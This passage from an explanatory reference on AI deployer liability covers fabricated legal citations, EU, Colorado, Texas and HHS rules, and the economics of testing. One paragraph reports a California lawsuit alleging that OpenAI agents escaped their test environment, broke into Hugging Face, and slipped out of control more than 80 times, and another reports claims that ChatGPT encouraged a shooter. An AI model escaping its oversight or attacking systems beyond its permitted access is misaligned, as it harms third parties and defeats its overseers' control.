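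The number of cases also makes it less believable that a lawyer didn't know AI can invent citations, since lawyers are supposed to read court decisions. By late 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded several hundred decisions about such citations from around the world in a public list.

The courts did not need a theory of constructive knowledge to reach these results. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it. A lawyer who does not look up the cases cited in the filing breaks this rule whether or not chatbots are known to invent cases. Knowledge of how chatbots fail has mostly affected whether the lawyer has an excuse and how severe the penalty should be.

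Restrepo and colleagues argue that invented cases are foreseeable rather than random, because a model can cross a calculable threshold at which it switches from sound legal reasoning to fabrication. In their worked example, a simulated model produces six correct pieces of legal analysis and then an invented case. A lawyer who checked only the opening paragraphs would find them accurate and might trust the rest, so the example is a useful warning against spot checks. It is weak evidence that anyone can predict when a commercial chatbot will fail, because it reduces a system with billions of parameters to a single component, and the threshold depends on numbers that the researchers assigned to each type of content. Judges have not needed this argument, because chatbots have invented cases often enough to make the risk foreseeable.

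Lawyers are unusual among deployers of AI because they have a personal duty to the court, receive guidance from their profession, and are judged by the people the error misled. They are also trained to do the check that would have caught it. The reasoning in their cases is closest to *Johnson v. American Standard*, where the court treated an air-conditioning technician as knowing what his trade had known for decades. The legal profession acquired its common knowledge of AI errors in about two years.

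### What suits against developers add

A ruling against a developer shows little about what a deployer should have known, but it can show what kind of evidence counts as notice.

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, came to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

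The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued that earlier Autopilot crashes had put the company on notice that drivers stopped paying attention and that the system could fail to detect obstacles. After investigating a fatal 2016 crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had publicly recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Earlier crashes are especially important for punitive damages because they help show that a company understood the danger and went ahead. But jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the earlier crashes contributed to the verdict.

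OpenAI has argued the opposite in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument relies on the distinction between general and particular knowledge that also protected Cox and Twitter. The analogy is imperfect because Cox only carried its customers' data, while ChatGPT took part in the conversations.

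States have tried to use developers' own publications to show that they had notice of a risk. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

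According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That argument may not help it on the issue of notice. If every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the problem was unforeseeable, though it may still have taken reasonable precautions.

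Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses them of ignoring "internal and external" safety warnings about ChatGPT. The external warnings matter most for deployers, who could have read them too. Neither state has yet had to prove its allegations at trial.

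### Where knowledge was decided

| Matter | What could count as notice | Did anyone decide what the company knew or should have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Vendors' disclaimers, its own false alerts, known racial gaps in accuracy | No. It settled. |
| Air Canada | Its own web page, which contradicted the chatbot | No. The tribunal found a lack of care. |
| Aesthetify | The well-known tendency of chatbots to hallucinate | Only as an alternative ground |
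| UnitedHealth | Alleged losses on appeal | Not yet |
| Workday | Research on bias in hiring software | No. The surviving claims do not require it. |
| Lawyers | Earlier rulings, professional guidance, press reports | Yes, increasingly against them |
| Tesla | Earlier crashes and a federal safety recommendation | By a jury that gave no reasons |
| OpenAI (California) | Its own warnings and earlier incidents | Not yet |

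In the matters involving deployers, no court held that a company should have known of a particular published evaluation. Plaintiffs have mostly had easier ways to win, or better evidence in the company's own files. The exceptions are likely to be claims for physical injury, such as those brought by patients harmed by a triage assistant. These victims have no contract to enforce, no misleading statement to point to, and often no access to the company's records until a judge orders disclosure.

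Judges have held lawyers, and in Hamm the cosmetic-treatment business Aesthetify, only to the most general published knowledge about AI failure, which is that chatbots make things up. That is enough for a lawyer, because looking up every citation catches every invented case, whichever model produced it. It was enough for Aesthetify because the company could predict the question and already knew the true answer. But a hospital that knows only that AI makes mistakes cannot infer that its triage assistant ranks messages in Spanish too low, and rereading every message would defeat the purpose of buying the assistant. The hospital needs that specific finding to decide which messages to reread, and no court has yet said whether it is expected to have found it.

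## What do statutes already require deployers to find out?

None of the main AI statutes in Europe or the United States requires companies to look for published findings about the AI they use, though such a requirement could settle what the courts have left open. The statutes mostly require developers to pass on what they know and deployers to monitor their own systems. In 2026, legislators delayed or narrowed two of the broadest, the EU's AI Act and Colorado's. The closest thing to a duty to read the research is in a US federal anti-discrimination rule for health care.

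### "Reason to consider" in the EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The Act divides those duties between deployers and "providers", roughly what this reference calls developers.

Article 13 requires a provider to supply instructions that describe any "known or foreseeable circumstance" in which using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The word "foreseeable" extends the duty beyond the provider's own test results. If an outside evaluation had shown that the model inside a triage assistant under-rates Spanish messages, the provider would struggle to justify leaving that out of the instructions.

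Deployers have to follow those instructions. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* also requires them to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and monitor how it operates. If they have "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using it. The risk has to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, so an occasional minor error would not count.

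"Reason to consider" resembles the American "reason to know", so an evaluation that nobody at the hospital group had seen would not trigger the duty. But the threshold is lower, since the deployer needs only a reason to think that the system *may* present a risk. A director who had read both the evaluation and the nurse's complaint would probably have met that threshold, and would have had to suspend the assistant, not just test it. In a survey of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, Perez found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven.

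The duty to monitor gives the deployer some facts it might otherwise lack. A hospital that never looked at its logs could not easily plead ignorance of a pattern in them, much as American trucking companies could not plead ignorance of their own records. But deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the instructions never mention comparing languages, a hospital could follow them carefully and still miss the problem. Article 26 does not mention outside research, so a published finding normally reaches the deployer only if the provider puts it in the instructions or a staff member happens to read it.

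### What the delay leaves in force

None of this binds deployers yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone these duties because, according to its preamble, the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies meant to check compliance were late. Article 26 now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by EU product safety law, such as many medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Article 13 is in the same delayed chapter, so providers do not yet have to write the instructions deployers would rely on.

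A general duty on "AI literacy" applies to deployers of every kind of AI system. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate. Since the Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A bank could meet that duty with a staff course on how chatbots produce false information, without learning anything about the errors its own chatbot makes.

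The treatment of deployers is clearest in a ban, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the preamble, a provider can break the ban without intending such images if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to generate such material. An advertising agency whose image generator produced such a picture by accident would not violate the ban, even if published tests had shown that the generator lacked safeguards.

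The Omnibus also weakened one excuse for not testing. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, and without it a company may be unable to check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently. Deployers may now process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary, and with safeguards. The rule does not require them to check for bias.

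A duty can affect a negligence claim before it takes effect. In *Baker*, the trial judge dated average employers' liability from about two years after the terms of a coming European noise directive became generally known. A court judging a hospital's conduct in early 2027 might similarly treat Article 26 as a sign of what careful deployers were already preparing to do. The comparison is limited, because the noise directive specified how loud was too loud, while Article 26 sets out a procedure and deployers still have to find out which software fails. The hospital could also point out that EU legislators had decided companies needed more time.

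### Europe's new product liability rules

Under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026, the injured person does not have to prove fault, so what anyone knew matters much less. Makers keep the defense for undiscoverable defects that was at issue in *Commission v United Kingdom*. A vendor that kept control of its triage assistant through updates would have to show that nobody could have discovered the defect while it had that control, so an evaluation published after the sale could defeat the defense.

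The directive's rules on evidence may matter more to patients than the defense does. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses to comply, or if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The delay to the AI Act makes the second ground less useful, because fewer mandatory requirements apply to AI for now.

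A deployer can become a defendant under the directive by substantially modifying a product outside the original maker's control and then putting it back into use or on the market. A patient's claim against the vendor could also hurt a hospital group that has modified nothing. Suppose the court ordered the vendor to hand over its emails, and one of them warned the group about Spanish messages. Unless the court restricted its use, the patient could rely on that email in a separate negligence claim as evidence that the group actually knew.

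### Colorado's retreat to "known"

Colorado came closest to holding deployers responsible for risks described in published findings. Its 2024 AI act would have required deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination caused by AI. A company that used hiring software already shown to mark down women would have struggled to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

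Colorado's act never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty of care for both developers and deployers, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. From January 1, 2027, the new act applies to software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance.

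Three grades of knowledge appear in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, nearly all of them for developers:

- A developer must tell deployers about "known" limitations and risks, so it need not disclose what better testing would have revealed.
- It must also tell them about any update that it "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to change the system's performance materially.
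- A company that makes a component does not count as a developer if someone builds the component into a covered system without its "actual knowledge".

Deployers must notify people that they use such software, explain within 30 days how it contributed to an unfavorable decision, and keep records for three years. They must also offer human review of those decisions where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the "material limitations" of the software's output. A bank that rejects loan applications partly on a software score therefore needs somebody who understands what the score tends to get wrong. That information would normally come from the developer's documents, and the act does not require the bank to look further.

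For a deployer, knowledge mainly affects how the state enforces the act. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, but can skip this step if the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that this exception should cover only systemic or uncorrected failures. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that such a statement does not bind the office.

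The office has until January 1 to adopt its rules. A draft from August, which it has since revised, addressed a problem the hospital group also had, that the evaluation named the model but not the assistant. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require a company that builds its product on someone else's covered system to obtain the original developer's documentation and make it available to its own customers. The hospital group would gain little, because the act largely exempts health care providers operating in Colorado. They need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, except when they use AI to hire staff or decide who gets financial assistance.

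California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, and they give deployers an incentive to understand their software. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the regulations apply only if software makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A company that is covered and uses software to assess applicants' abilities can avoid offering an opt-out if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, which is hard to establish without testing it.

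### Federal pressure on the states

Colorado's act may not survive in its present form. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 act, arguing that its discrimination provisions would force developers to alter their models' answers to suit the state's views. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the suit, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). An order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days to seek an injunction after the state adopts final rules, and it expressly covers legislation that replaces the 2024 act, so the challenge could resume early in 2027.

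Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported that the FTC has proposed a policy statement warning companies that they may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state laws. An executive order or a policy statement cannot repeal a state statute, but a company facing both a state attorney general and the FTC may reasonably hesitate to comply with the statute.

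These objections are about changing what a model says. Opponents would have much less to object to in a state law that required deployers only to read published findings and check their own systems, at least until a company had to act on what it found. The objections also don't apply to ordinary negligence law, which long predates AI.

### Intent in Texas

By contrast, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. A published finding of bias would therefore be of little help in a case against a Texas employer that had never read it. Even an employer that had read it and kept using the system would not necessarily have intended to discriminate.

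The act does reward companies that investigate. A defendant can avoid liability if it discovered the violation through red-teaming or other testing, or through feedback from others. It can also rely on its own internal review if it substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework, such as the one published by NIST. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can sue, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

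### Incident reports that deployers do not receive

Other state laws require developers to report the kind of information that deployers need, but not to the deployers. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information, from which a company using a model involved in a reported incident would normally learn nothing about its own system.

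New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report to the state. Neither law requires a developer to send the report to its customers.

A deployer can hardly be charged with knowledge of a report that the state keeps secret. Even if the reports were public, deployers would learn little from them about everyday failures, because these laws cover catastrophes such as losing control of a model. A chatbot that misquotes interest rates, or a triage assistant that delays one patient's care, would not have to be reported. California also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Deployers can read those reports, but the risk assessments in them are about catastrophic harm too.

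The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. It would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care over foreseeable risks or failing to warn about them. A deployer would generally take on a developer's liability only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, so failing to read about a defect would not usually make it liable as a developer. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by the end of its current term in January 2027.

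### The rule on patient care decision tools

The federal rule closest to the hospital group's situation is 45 CFR 92.210, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits health care providers that receive federal funds from discriminating on grounds such as race or national origin through tools that support clinical decisions. Since May 1, 2025, these providers have also had an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use such traits as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

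That is a duty to find out, even if no one has complained. In the explanation it published with the rule, HHS added that a provider should consult publicly available sources or ask the developer if it has reason to believe that a tool uses such a trait, or knows or should know that the tool could discriminate. HHS also said it would consider the provider's size and resources, whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination, and whether the provider had a process for evaluating its tools.

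It is debatable whether the duty covers the triage assistant. Regulators have long treated poor service to people with limited English as a possible form of national-origin discrimination. The assistant has no field for a patient's origin, but the language of a patient's messages is part of what it reads. The group could argue that language isn't an input that "measures" national origin. The patient could answer that the general ban on discriminating through such tools applies however the bias arises, and that the nurse's complaint was a reason to ask the vendor.

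The rule would help the patient most as evidence of what a reasonable hospital does. It shows that in 2024 a federal agency thought hospitals could be expected to look up published information about their software, which answers the objection that no hospital does so. But the rule covers only discrimination. If the assistant under-rated messages about chest pain in every language, the rule would not require anyone to look for the problem. A later administration can also rewrite the rule without Congress, because it is a regulation.

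### The laws side by side

| Law | Who is covered | Words on knowledge | What a deployer must find out | Defense or way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployers of high-risk systems | "Reason to consider" that there may be a risk | How its own system is operating, as the instructions direct | Banks and other financial firms can rely on their existing governance rules for monitoring |
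| EU Product Liability Directive (products marketed after December 9, 2026) | Makers, some sellers, and companies that substantially modify a product | None for the claim itself | Nothing, unless it has modified the product | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Developers and deployers, with most health care exempt | "Known" limitations for developers; "knowingly" for enforcement | Enough for a human reviewer to understand the software's limitations | Usually 60 days to fix a violation |
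| Texas act (since January 2026) | Developers and deployers | "Intent" | Nothing | The company found the violation through its own testing |
| 45 CFR 92.210 (duty to identify since May 2025) | Health care providers with federal funds | "Reasonable efforts" | Which tools use protected traits as inputs | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Reporting duties triggered by incidents | Nothing | Does not arise for deployers |
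| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | "Foreseeable" risks for developers, intentional misuse for deployers | Nothing | The deployer neither modified nor misused the system |

Complying with these laws does not settle a negligence claim. Under Colorado's act, compliance is no defense to violations of other laws, and Article 26 leaves deployers' other legal obligations in place. American courts generally treat safety statutes as a minimum that a reasonable company may have to exceed. A Colorado hospital that posted the required notice about advanced technologies would have met almost all of the AI act's requirements for treating patients, but a patient whose urgent message sat at the bottom of the queue could still argue that a careful hospital would have checked.

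## Would a duty to know make companies test more, or less?

If a hospital tests its AI triage assistant, a patient who sues can usually obtain the results, so a hospital can avoid creating evidence against itself by not testing. A duty to know is meant to remove that advantage, but it could also increase the legal risk of holding test results, and companies might then test less. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly for makers of chemicals and consumer products.

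### Immunity for ignorance

In 1984 the US National Research Council reported that no toxicity information existed for about 80% of the 48,523 chemicals sold without much regulation. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) partly blames the courts. People who sue over a cancer they blame on a chemical must produce research showing that it can cause cancer. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, which in the mid-1990s cost $2 million to $4 million per chemical. If it does none, the victims usually have no case, and if it finds a danger, it has supplied their missing evidence. Wagner calls these effects "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge".

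Judge Wisdom's opinion in *Borel* requires manufacturers to test, but this duty helps only plaintiffs who can already prove that the product hurt them. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose research was state of the art. Wagner doubts that this defense reassures anyone, because plaintiffs can often choose which state to sue in, and a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short. Compulsory testing before sale worked better, but 25% of drug ingredients and 38% of pesticide ingredients still had no toxicity information.

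Wagner limits the argument to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. Some AI failures don't fit that description. A customer whose chatbot misquoted a loan, for example, can compare the answer with the contract. But a patient whose message waited too long may never learn that software ranked it, and a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. In such cases, a company that doesn't test may be as safe from lawsuits as the chemical makers were.

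But testing AI is often much cheaper than testing chemicals, so outsiders are more likely to do it. Researchers at the University of Michigan exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model using their own hospital's records. A company that counts on nobody finding out takes a bigger risk when a study requires a few hundred paired messages than when it requires years of animal experiments.

### When it pays to find out

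Suppose a company is about to deploy an AI system that has a 20% chance of containing a failure that will cause $5 million of harm unless it is fixed. A test that always detects the failure costs $100,000, and a fix that removes it costs $500,000.

The test costs $100,000, and one time in five the company also needs a $500,000 fix. Testing therefore costs the company an average of $200,000 and prevents an average of $1 million of harm. Society gains $800,000, but whether the company gains depends on what it would have paid without testing.

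| Rule | What an untested company expects to pay | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| Only actual knowledge counts | Nothing | No |
| Constructive knowledge, and victims win 10% of the time | $100,000 | No |
| Constructive knowledge, and victims win 40% of the time | $400,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, and victims trace 15% of the harm to the company | $150,000 | No |
| Strict liability, and victims trace 90% of the harm to the company | $900,000 | Yes |

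If testing costs $200,000 and would prevent a failure that has a 20% chance of causing $5 million of harm, the expected harm is $1 million. A company that considers only its own costs will then test if its chance of being held liable for the failure exceeds 20%, because 20% of $1 million is $200,000. The threshold falls to 2% if the failure would cause $50 million of harm. If it would cause only $1 million, testing costs as much as the expected harm it prevents, and there is no reason for the law to encourage it.

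In a formal analysis, Shavell (1992, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*) found that strict liability leads companies to investigate as much as they should, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes also keeps everything an investigation saves. Negligence has the same effect if courts judge both the decision to investigate and the precautions that followed. If courts look only at the precautions, companies may learn too little or too much. A rule that charges companies with whatever a reasonable inquiry would have shown is close to the form of negligence in which courts judge both.

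A company could test more than is worthwhile for society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, trace this point to a 1992 article by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, who argued that a careful company escapes liability even for harm that its care did not prevent. Suppose the fix leaves a tenth of the harm, and courts always make untested companies pay but never make a company pay once it has tested and fixed its system. Not counting the price of the test, testing then saves the company $900,000 on average but saves society only $800,000, because victims still suffer an average of $100,000 in uncompensated harm. The company would buy a test costing $850,000, which is more than the test is worth to society.

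That is a minor worry as long as most AI tests are cheap. But a court could create the same problem by expecting a two-doctor clinic to commission a study that costs more than any harm the clinic's software is likely to do.

### Strict liability and getting caught

Strict liability seems like the simpler remedy, because nobody would have to decide whether a reasonable hospital would have found an evaluation, or whether a nurse's complaint and an analyst's reading together amounted to knowledge. Victims would still have to prove that the system hurt them.

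Wagner objects that Shavell's result assumes victims can get the evidence they need from someone other than the company. If they can't, a strictly liable company that avoids testing may never pay. UnitedHealth's policyholders allegedly appealed about 0.2% of the time. If victims of a faulty system sued as rarely, the company in the example would expect to pay about $2,000 under strict liability and would not spend $200,000 on testing.

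The choice between strict liability and a duty to know therefore matters most when victims can notice a harm but cannot show that carelessness caused it. A customer misled by a bank's chatbot knows what it said but not what the bank knew about it, so strict liability greatly raises the customer's chance of winning. It does little for patients who never learn that software ranked their messages. A requirement to tell them could help them under either rule.

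Strict liability also has a drawback that a duty to know avoids. A deployer would have to pay even for failures that no testing could have found. Economists mostly see this as an advantage, since the company's prices then reflect the harm its product does. But a hospital may be unable to raise its prices, and might drop software that helps more patients than it hurts.

### The test record as evidence

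So far, a company that tests has been able to remove the failure completely. Now suppose the fix leaves a tenth of the harm, so a company that tests still causes $100,000 of harm on average. If victims of an untested company win 25% of the time, not testing costs the company $250,000.

Testing and fixing still cost $200,000. But suppose the victims' chance of winning rises to 80% if their lawyers can show a jury the company's own test report describing the failure. The company then expects to pay another $80,000, for a total of $280,000, and not testing is cheaper. If the lawyers cannot use the report, the chance stays at 25%, the total is $225,000, and the company tests.

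This is the strongest argument for keeping test records out of court, as some US laws do for certain kinds of self-testing. But with these numbers, secrecy changes the company's decision only if victims of an untested company win between about 22% and 28% of the time. Below that range the company would not test even in secret, and above it the company would test even if its records were public. Raising victims' chance of winning against an untested company from 25% to 30% would also lead the company to test, and victims could still use the records as evidence.

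A court could also treat a company that tested and fixed its system as having taken reasonable care. Testing would then cost only $200,000, however frank the report. The 80% figure depends on juries punishing companies for knowing about a failure they tried to reduce. A jury might do that, but it would be misapplying negligence law, under which a company that responds reasonably to what it knows has done its duty.

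How well the fix works matters as much as the report. If the fix leaves half the harm instead of a tenth, the range in which secrecy matters widens to between 40% and 60%. Instructions and filters make many language model failures rarer without eliminating them. A company that expects to find a failure it can only partly repair has the most reason to fear that its own records will be used against it.

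Higher damages do not always lead a company to test. In the version where a tenth of the harm remains, doubling every award means that not testing costs the company $500,000 and testing costs $360,000, so it starts to test. In the version where half remains, testing costs $600,000 and not testing costs $250,000. Doubling the awards widens that gap, because testing then costs $1 million and not testing costs $500,000.

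Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified this trap in criminal law, where a company can be guilty of crimes its employees commit on the job. A company that polices its staff prevents some crimes but uncovers others, for which the government may prosecute it. Suppose that without policing, employees commit ten crimes and the government detects 10% of them, which leads to one fine on average. With policing, they commit only six, but the government detects 25%, which leads to one and a half fines. Policing cuts crime by 40% but raises the company's expected fines by half. Larger fines make the company even less willing to police its staff.

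The disincentive to test is strongest for systems already in use. A hospital that tests its assistant after two years may discover what went wrong for earlier patients, and its report could help them prove that the software delayed their care. Suppose the failure, if present, has already caused $2 million of harm, and a report would raise the earlier victims' chance of winning from 5% to 25%. That adds $80,000 to the expected cost of testing. A company that tests a system before first using it has no earlier victims, so a duty to test is easiest to obey at the time of purchase.

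Companies don't know these percentages, so their managers rely on what lawyers tell them. A few well-publicized verdicts based on internal tests could deter many companies from testing, even if such verdicts were rare. Managers also have personal reasons to put tests off. Wagner cites research suggesting that managers who defer safety work can expect to have been promoted, perhaps at another company, by the time the harm appears.

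### What a published finding changes

Companies have more reason to test when someone else has already found a problem. In the example where the fix works completely, suppose an outside evaluation raises the chance that the company's system has the failure from 20% to 60%. Testing now costs $400,000 on average, because the company will probably need the fix, but it prevents $3 million of harm. The company tests if its chance of having to pay for the harm exceeds about 13%, down from 20%. The evaluation also makes the company more likely to have to pay, because victims can use it to argue that the company should have known.

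If the failure is 90% likely given the evaluation, testing first costs $550,000 on average, while applying the fix straight away costs $500,000. A hospital in that position should have its nurses reread the Spanish messages without testing first.

Favorable published evaluations rightly lead companies to test less. If a sound evaluation lowers the chance of a failure to 2%, testing costs $110,000 on average and prevents only $100,000 of harm. Requiring every deployer to test regardless of what others had published would waste money in such cases.

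These effects depend on somebody running the first test. If the law held deployers to know only published findings, a company would risk nothing by ignoring unpublished failures, and each could wait for another to look. Wagner points out that safety research is a "free good", since competitors benefit from one manufacturer's tests without paying for them. If a hundred hospitals use the same assistant, a separate $100,000 test at each would cost $10 million in total, while one shared test would cost each hospital $1,000. A shared test can't replace local checks where results depend on the patients, as they did for the sepsis model, but it could help every hospital decide which checks to run.

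### Insurance

Insurers often pay a company's damages. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model a company that dislikes risk and can buy liability insurance. They find that the company may refuse free information about a danger, under strict liability as well as negligence.

A company may choose not to test its system because, if it learns the system is dangerous, it must pay more for precautions and insurance from then on. If it doesn't know, it can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. Not testing therefore protects it from the risk of higher costs. Testing would save money by helping the company choose better precautions, but in some cases the company values that saving less than the protection. The effect is weaker in practice than in the model, because most policies last a year and an insurer can raise the price after a claim.

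Insurers can also reverse the effect by asking for test results. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers carry out or require performance evaluations and red-teaming, and use the scores to set prices. An untested company would then pay higher premiums immediately, whether or not any victim sued. Few insurers can do this yet. Most of the risk from AI agents falls under general policies that neither mention nor price it, and some insurers have responded by excluding it, which leaves companies to bear the losses themselves. An exclusion restores the incentive to test, at least for companies that could afford to pay a judgment.

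### What developers and evaluators would publish

A duty to know what others have published could also change what those others publish. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a company that can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the company announces good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because they can't tell companies with bad results from companies that never tested.

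If the law requires companies to disclose what they find, buyers are better informed about what companies know, but companies find out less because disclosing a bad result reduces their sales. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, depending on which effect is larger. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion for negligence, though they assume that every company takes proper care and so never pays damages. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect because buyers expect compensation and have no reason to care about the risk. Where buyers can take precautions, a strictly liable seller wants to announce bad results because it pays for accidents that better-informed buyers would have avoided.

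Many AI developers can hide, as in the model, because so many AI systems have no published safety result that one more hardly stands out.

Treating deployers as knowing published findings would give developers a new motive to publish, because publishing could shift liability to their customers. Suppose a system will cause $1 million of harm on average and victims always recover their losses. If the developer publishes nothing, courts make it pay $600,000 and the deployer $400,000. If it publishes a vague disclaimer, courts move half of its share to the deployer, who cannot do anything useful with the warning. If it publishes a precise finding, the deployer becomes wholly responsible but can test and fix the system for $200,000, leaving $100,000 of harm. The precise finding costs the developer $400,000 in lost sales, more than the $300,000 in liability it would keep with the vague disclaimer.

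| What the developer publishes | Cost to the developer | Cost to the deployer | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| "May produce inaccurate results" | $300,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A precise finding | $400,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

The developer prefers the disclaimer, which is the worst outcome for the deployer and no better for the public than silence. If courts gave disclaimers no weight, a disclaimer would cost the developer the same $600,000 as silence, and publishing the precise finding would become its cheapest choice. So a duty to know would encourage useful publication only if vague warnings did not trigger it.

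Even then, some customers would rather not be told. The deployer in the table benefits from the precise finding because it can test and fix the system. A small clinic that could do neither would take on the developer's share of the liability without any benefit, unless a court accepted that the clinic could have done little. It might reasonably buy from a vendor that published less, and more candid vendors would lose business.

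Universities and nonprofits that test other people's models have no sales to lose, and some would welcome a rule that gave companies a reason to read their work. But the rule would also expose them to more opposition. Wagner (2004) warned that when the stakes are high, companies avoid producing incriminating information and also "invest in discrediting public research". *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2023) describes a "playbook" that companies have used to manipulate the scientific record, especially in biomedicine. At present, mainly developers have a motive to attack an unfavorable evaluation. If the evaluation also put thousands of deployers on notice, the deployers would share that motive, and an evaluator that relied on a developer for access to a model might soften its wording or delay publication.

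Rane suggests a way to reward developers that publish evaluations of their models. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously hurt someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by releasing a full analysis of how its model behaves, or by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative range of real uses. Publication would then reduce liability because the developer had investigated its model, not because it had warned its customers. The proposal would work only if courts could tell a full analysis from a flattering one, which would require knowing roughly what a thorough test should have covered.

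## What has happened where the law punished or protected self-testing?

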